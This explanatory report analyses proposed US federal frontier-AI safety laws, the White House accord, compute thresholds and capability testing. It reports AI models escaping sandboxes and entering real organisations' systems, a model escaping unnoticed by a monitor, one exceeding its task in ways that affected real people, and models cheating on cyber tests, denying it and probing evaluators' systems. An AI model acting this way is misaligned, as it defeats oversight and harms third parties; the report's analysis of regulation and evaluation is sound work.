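# Enforcing federal AI safety requirements and assessing the risk of AI projects

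## Federal AI safety requirements and who would enforce them

Federal AI safety requirements are legal duties that the United States government would place on the companies building the most capable AI systems, to prevent those systems from causing large-scale deaths or damage. As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposes such duties. Six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, several states have passed laws, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would create a regulator inside the Department of Commerce. The bills differ over what companies must do, who would check that they do it, and what the government could do to companies that fail to comply.

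### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, while a specialized program does one job, such as reading X-rays. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers usually use training compute as a stand-in, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that a given safety law applies to is called a covered developer.

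The harm that these rules aim at has a technical name, catastrophic risk, and the July bill defines it closely. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a company, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

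- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes lawful federal government activity, harm to which an AI model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

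The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that could foreseeably happen, so a risk can qualify before anyone has died. Deciding whether it does takes judgment, and two regulators could disagree about the same model. Much also depends on the words "single incident," which appear in the July bill. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with an earlier federal draft, found those words in the state laws but not in the draft. Suppose a thousand copies of a model, running without human oversight, each steal $2 million from a different bank. The $2 billion total is well over the bill's threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft is far below it if they count separately. The bill's definitions do not settle how to count them.

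Most of the problems people complain about in AI fall outside the definition. Lost jobs, biased hiring software and chatbots that give children bad advice may all call for regulation, but that regulation belongs in other laws.

Recent events have come closer to the third item on the list. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models escaped test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. None of these killed 50 people or cost $1 billion. They fit better under another term in the July bill, "critical safety incident," which is an event a developer must report. The term covers unauthorized access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic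 risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Loss of control qualifies regardless of deaths or financial damage, so a regulator would learn of an escape even if it did little damage.

### What a developer would have to do

Almost all the requirements in the federal proposals are duties to report, follow a safety framework, pass an assessment or obey an order. The July FRONTIER Act includes all four, so it serves as an example here, although its sponsors have since split over a later version.

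Reporting is the lightest requirement. Under the bill, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.

A safety framework, which the July text calls a frontier AI framework, is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In it, the company explains at what point a model's abilities would become dangerous, how it checks each model against that point, how it decides whether to release the model or let its own staff use it, and how it protects the weights from theft. The company writes the framework itself, subject to minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue.

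The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' risk management. The IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This cost-benefit test is loose, because a company with a very useful model could pass it while carrying a risk that most people would find alarming.

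Finally, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could not fall back on its own rules, and would break the law if it did not comply.

### A requirement and its enforcement

A requirement specifies what a company must do, and enforcement is whatever penalizes or prevents violations. A law can have many requirements but very little enforcement.

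A developer might publish a framework promising that none of its engineers will use a new model until the company has tested it for dangerous abilities. If testing fell behind schedule and the engineers wanted the model, the company might give it to them untested. If the framework was voluntary, the company would be embarrassed if anyone found out. A company whose only duty under a statute was to publish a framework would still have obeyed the law, because its framework would still be public.

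The July bill would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because of the words "comply with," a developer that breaks its own framework would violate federal law. The developer would also have to pay for an outside audit every year to check whether it kept to the framework. The Attorney General, along with any state attorneys general who opt in, would enforce the bill and could seek civil penalties for each day of violation.

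The company could also avoid a violation by removing the testing rule from its framework before handing over the model, as long as the framework still meets the government's minimum requirements. The July text requires the company to publish a justification for a significant change like this, but allows it 30 days after the change to do so. The value of requiring companies to follow their own rules therefore depends heavily on the minimum requirements, which do not exist yet.

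In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow "even their own commitments to security and safety" (ARI, 2026). The signatories are campaigning for a law, and their wording is strong. But their point about visibility is hard to dispute, because what outsiders know about the escapes of 2026 comes largely from the companies' own disclosures.

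### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation. In June 2026, the president signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the president's new term for AI, followed on September 29. On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

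The signatories of the two-page accord were the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company appears as xAI in September reports and as SpaceX in December ones. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies said they should set up. Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team would check that those controls work, and an outside auditor would check them again. An independent committee of the company's board would receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

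The September text had no dates, but the administration's AI task force settled some when it met the six companies on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is softer for the board committee meeting on compliance, which the companies will "aim to" hold by the same January date.

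These commitments cover whether a company has a team, an auditor, a set of standards and a meeting, but not how safe its models must be. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that missing a date carries no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In the example of the untested model, an auditor might well discover what had happened, but the auditor's report would go to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord gives no government body the power to act on it.

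The accord's main advantage is speed. Its auditors are due about three months after the signing, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act a large developer would owe its first compliance audit a year after enactment. Even if the bill were signed on January 1, 2027, it would produce nothing comparable until 2028. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

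California, New York and Illinois each have a binding state law on frontier AI. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, compares the three most important federal proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and the journalists call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

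The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals and exists in two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first on July 23, 2026 with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), places greater duties on larger developers. It would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office wrote in its summary that this clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally on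 the new bill, though Trahan is still talking with him. Hashim and colleagues judge the revision the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to IVOs.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so this one has no bill number and its wording may well change. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and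 Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally, and models would have to meet government standards. Much of this power would go to the Commerce Department's existing center for testing advanced AI, now called CAISSI (the draft uses its old name, CAISI). The center could limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid AI research that runs without people. The draft is weakest on timing, because most measures would wait 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halts would start almost at once.

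Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the introduction of the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would evaluate the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That is surprising, given that the accord and the executive order are both voluntary on paper, and it suggests that companies may already treat the government's view of a new model as more than advice.

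Another bill may follow. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report in September that the Senate majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating over a duty of care, an obligation to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Their draft would let the government block certain models, let companies challenge a block in federal court, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet published any text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

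None of the three proposals has become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The proposals differ on who should decide what counts as safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer writes the rules and outsiders judge them. ARI and its co-signers asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies," to set the standards, and the SAFE AI draft takes that approach. The argument for letting companies write the first draft is that they know their models best and that federal rules quickly become outdated in such a fast-moving field. The usual objection to letting any industry assess its own work applies here too, and the escapes of 2026 have made it easier to argue. But government standards require much more of the government, because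 the agency setting them has to know how strict to make them.

### The regulator's chain of tasks

Whichever design Congress chooses, the regulator would have the same four tasks. It must decide which companies and models the law covers. It must assess which projects are dangerous enough to need close supervision and which can go ahead with a few reports. It must find out what happens inside the companies, through their own reports, whistleblowers, or people with access to the building and the computers. And it must respond when something is wrong, with a demand for correction, a fine, a lawsuit or an order to stop.

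If any of these steps failed, the company with the untested model would escape serious consequences. The law might not cover the model because the company trained it with slightly less compute than the law's threshold. The regulator might have put the project in a low-risk class that gets no inspections. The audit might come eleven months after the engineers started using the model. Or the regulator might learn everything within a day but be able to threaten only a small fine, when a month's delay would cost the company far more.

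The following sections discuss these tasks in order, starting with coverage, and then discuss the staff, money and independence a regulator would need to carry them out.

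## Which developers and models the rules cover

Coverage determines whether a law applies to a company or model. It should be easy to determine, because thousands of companies build something with AI and a regulator has to exclude most of them using facts that their accountants and engineers already have. A covered model may turn out to be harmless, but finding that out takes testing and argument, which no agency could do for every model in the country.

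The filter can wrongly cover a harmless model, whose developer then does unnecessary paperwork, or miss a dangerous one, which the regulator may never hear about. How much each mistake matters depends on what the law requires. The lightest duties in the FRONTIER Act are only reports, so the bill would put little burden on a harmless company. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a start-up covered by mistake could lose months waiting for approval. The FRONTIER Act might therefore need a lower threshold than the MONITOR Act.

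### Counting the operations

American laws and bills on frontier AI mostly draw the line with training compute. Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more.

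Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, so the FRONTIER Act would cover the model. With 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold, though users might hardly notice the difference between the two models. No developer would reach the threshold by accident, because 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need almost four months to do so.

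Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, so a model with 2 trillion parameters might count as if it had 250 billion.

The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. Producing an attempt takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. If the 500-billion-parameter model produced and learned from 5 trillion tokens of attempts, it would use another 2 × 10^25 operations. That would raise the smaller version's total from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further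 training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

Neither the formula nor the July text counts the computation a model uses to answer. A model that reasons at length before replying can often solve problems it would fail if it answered at once, but its training compute is the same either way. A developer can also run a thousand copies together, or give the model better tools, without adding to that total.

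### The tiers in the July FRONTIER Act

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has three risk tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It owes the government reports on incidents and the public a report on each new model.
- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
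- A *very large frontier developer* had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also retain an IVO.

A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates and are assessed on the first day of every month. Development spending means the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The list does not include running finished models for customers.

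A company moves up a tier only if it passes both money tests. A lab that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. A lab that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might be in this position, although the bill elsewhere treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk. Using the spending test alone would move such a lab up a tier.

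The definition of an affiliate also has a gap. Read literally, it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary," so a parent that owns a lab directly might not count. The drafters presumably meant to include direct ownership, and a few extra words would fix the definition.

A more serious problem is that the bill would let the Under Secretary "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary would also have to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same dangerous ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could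 reach and publish that conclusion, but Congress would have to act on it.

Companies would understandably want the one-way rule, since it stops an agency from extending its own reach. Similar worries shaped California's law, SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the state attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

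### Where other laws draw the line

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying an advanced system. The bill also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but has no revenue or spending test. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce, and it counts publishing an open-source system as deployment. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition with a higher or lower threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

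SB 53 combines the two approaches. Most of its requirements apply only when a company had more than $500 million in revenue in the past calendar year and its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower, at an average of about $17 million a year, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the Act's $1 billion spending test.

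The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold.

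| Law or bill | Status | Training threshold | Company test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 10^26 | Revenue and spending, for the upper tiers | Commerce Department, upward only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | 10^26 | None | Energy Department, with Congress's approval |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue, for most duties | State legislature |
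| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 | None | European Commission, either way |

An American version of the European figure caused a dispute in October 2026, when *Politico* published a leaked discussion draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in a post that the draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces part of the post.

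If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A well-funded start-up can afford the smaller sum, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper. But most software companies adapt models that others have trained, so it is a stretch to say the rules cover "most of Silicon Valley" unless adapting a model counts as training one.

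Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model might count as having trained a frontier model. The act's compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Suppose a five-person company downloads a model whose training took 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $5,000 fine-tuning it for law firms. The bill could mean that this company has now trained a frontier model and belongs in the lowest tier, or that only the original developer does. European guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification," but it defines that term by how a developer deploys a model, so the criteria might not settle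 who trained it.

A law with a low threshold can still be weak. The Anthropic draft would have covered more companies than the FRONTIER Act but given the government less power over them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today.

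### Whether compute still tracks danger

The case for compute thresholds was strong when governments adopted them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made it in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, recommending compute as an initial filter and other methods for judging risk. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can calculate the figure from its plans before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Chips, electricity use and cloud bills give inspectors evidence to check. And because large training runs are expensive, small companies and university laboratories fall below the threshold without having to apply for an exemption.

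A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 weakens this case. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated the figure from his co-founder Sam McCandlish, and that outsiders had assumed far more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out the later stages of training does not explain why these models fall below the threshold.

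The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26 operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now suggests roughly 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter. The formula then gives 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^25. Both figures are one commenter's guesses, but the revision shows how far off a careful outsider can be. Estimating compute from the chips and the length of a run is difficult partly because chips run faster when they use less precise numbers. Nesov puts the speed-up at 4.4 times on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so an outsider has to know which kind of arithmetic the developer used.

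Under the July FRONTIER Act, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, and its revenue and spending then decide its tier. But a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier model. Anthropic's safety framework would not have to cover it, and Anthropic would not have to publish a report when releasing it. The bill defines a critical safety incident in terms of frontier models, so Anthropic would have no duty to tell the government if it lost control of this model. The Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order against it unless it derived from a larger model that was already under an order.

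It was foreseeable that the compute threshold would miss some capable models. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a note that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Some surely were, but the threshold did not account for how much better smaller models would become.

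A threshold based on how well a model predicts text would have a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own figures and pointing out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes performance on many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan worries that such a limit would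 push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

The FRONTIER Act's count of operations is better than loss in this respect because it includes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 3 × 10^24 in two. The Under Secretary could go up to two years between reviews of the threshold. The exact rate is uncertain, but even if it were threefold, the operations needed would fall well below the European threshold within three years.

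Meanwhile, the number of models above any fixed threshold rises as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The Anthropic disclosure suggests treating such outside counts with some caution, but the upward trend seems right. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while models below it gain dangerous abilities. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models behind the frontier, but it would also leave more models with dangerous abilities uncovered.

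Some researchers have suggested a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, for instance one set at a tenth of its size. This would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but it would also release a model from supervision because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the first model could still do everything it could before. A moving threshold makes sense if the rules are meant to follow the newest and least understood models. To cover every model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, regulators would instead have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

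The law can still use compute as one criterion for coverage, since a training run above 10^26 operations deserves attention whatever model it produces, but compute no longer works as the only criterion. The obvious addition is a capability test, which would cover a model because of what it can do, although someone first has to decide which models to test.

### Covering companies instead of models

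Another approach is to regulate the company. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to companies with certain features, such as very high spending on AI research and development, instead of to models above a compute threshold.

Much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models. The same security team protects all of its model weights, so poor security puts them all at risk. Its engineers may use an unfinished model to write code for the next one, long before there is a product to regulate. It can also be hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing models and release versions along the way. If so, a regulator that counts computing operations for each model would first have to decide what counts as one model. Spending is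 easier to find in a company's accounts, and a better algorithm doesn't reduce it unless the company also decides to spend less.

Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The FRONTIER Act would probably not count the part spent on serving customers. But even if only a third went to development, Anthropic would reach the bill's $10 billion threshold in about nine months at that rate, well within the 36 months the bill allows. The spending test would therefore easily cover Anthropic, whatever the size of its individual models.

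The FRONTIER Act would use spending only to sort companies that it already covers. It would not cover a company that trained every model with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the company spent $40 billion a year. The simplest fix is to replace "and" with "or", so that the bill covers any company that has trained a model above that threshold or has spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI. The company's framework and incident reports would then have to cover all its most capable models. Limiting the spending test to general-purpose AI would exclude a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software.

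A developer's size is a poor measure by itself. A large retailer may have high revenue and no frontier model, while a lab with a few hundred employees may have one of the best in the world. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of a model, its tested properties and its impact, and favored combining compute with other measures. Ziosi lists which companies SB 53 should apply to among the choices California still faces at the start of implementation, more than a year after the law passed.

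### Small projects, copies and foreign developers

The main objection to company-based rules is that a dangerous project can be small. A biology laboratory might train a model on viral genomes for a few hundred thousand dollars. The laboratory would be too small to meet any revenue or spending test described above, and its model would not meet the FRONTIER Act's compute test. The bill would also exclude the model because it covers only models that are trained on broad data and suit many tasks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, addressed this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

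Defenders of company-based rules can reply that no single rule has to cover every project. The FRONTIER Act's duties, which include published frameworks, annual audits and permanent assessors, suit a company with thousands of staff. A biology laboratory would need something simpler, perhaps a special threshold like Biden's together with controls on who can order synthetic DNA. That design seems right to me, but the bill contains no such second rule, so for now it doesn't cover small projects.

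Distillation makes the small project more capable. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The July text counts the student's own training but has no rule for adding the operations used to train the teacher. The EU's AI Act goes a little further, and its recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company-based rule covers a company that distills its own model, because the same company is responsible for both models. It does not address an unrelated developer who collects outputs through an ordinary customer account.

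Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not require an unrelated company that distilled the model on its own to stop using the derived model.

On paper, the July text covers foreign developers, though it is an open question whether a US regulator could make them comply. It applies to an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," which includes trade between the United States and other countries, and it makes no exception for companies based abroad. A Chinese lab that sold American customers access to a large model would owe the same reports as OpenAI. Publishing the model's weights for anyone to download would probably count as deployment too, since the bill's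 definition includes making a model available for copying or modification.

Collecting those reports would be harder. A lab with no American office, staff or bank account has little to fear from an American fine, and the weights would stay on other people's computers whatever a court decided. American companies complain, with some reason, that strict rules could burden them but not their foreign competitors. That complaint is weaker when a foreign company wants American customers, because the government can then require compliance as a condition of market access. The EU similarly requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, with an exemption for open-source models that do not pose systemic risk.

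For open weights, the regulator would probably need to look at the American companies that use or host foreign models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a US company that owned or substantially modified one. A cloud company that merely hosted the weights and sold answers from them would have no duties under the July FRONTIER Act, because it had not trained a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Placing duties on hosts would not stop a determined user from running the model on private machines, but it would give the regulator a company within reach of American courts, which the developer may never be.

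## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A law that covers AI models based on what they can do needs a way to measure their capabilities. Tests that do this are called capability evaluations. Safety regulators care about the ones that measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help an untrained person make a weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing models, and governments run them too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 and says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

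### Ability, inclination and safeguards

A model may be able to do something dangerous and never do it. Evaluators therefore test its inclination to misbehave, usually called propensity, separately from its capability, by giving it ordinary work and a chance to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a test in which four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could have sabotaged safety research. The evaluators found no confirmed instances of sabotage. A safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections stop a user who asks for dangerous help. Evaluators switch these protections off for a capability test, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

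The same experiment can give very different numbers for what a model is able to do and what it does when asked. AISI told a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitoring program watched its actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives a success rate of 45% in the weakest sandbox, against less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The 45% is more relevant to a regulator worried that someone will steal the model's weights and train it not to refuse, while the 16% is closer to what the model does when somebody simply asks.

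A capability test can also expose a bad inclination by accident. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model found the data would have missed this more important result.

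### Building a test

In July 2026, CAISSI (then called CAISI) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI 2026) describes the tests in enough detail to show how a regulator would build such a test.

The regulator starts by specifying the harm. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test, since it covers everything from a guessed password to a disabled power grid. A testable version might be whether the model, working alone, can take over a small company's network once someone has given it access.

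Evaluators can't attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the harm. One task for Kimi K3 was to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another was to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a path for the attacker. A model that succeeds on it could probably take over a small, badly defended company, but the result is weak evidence that it could do the same to a bank.

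The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A weak result may only show that the evaluators gave the model poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at the network, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. If its true success rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten attempts would all fail. Evaluators who saw only those failures might conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

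Scores can also be too high, because models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did so. Most would not admit it when asked. One task was impossible because of a setup mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums, because the program that looks for cheating may miss some. So someone has to read the records of a test as well as its score.

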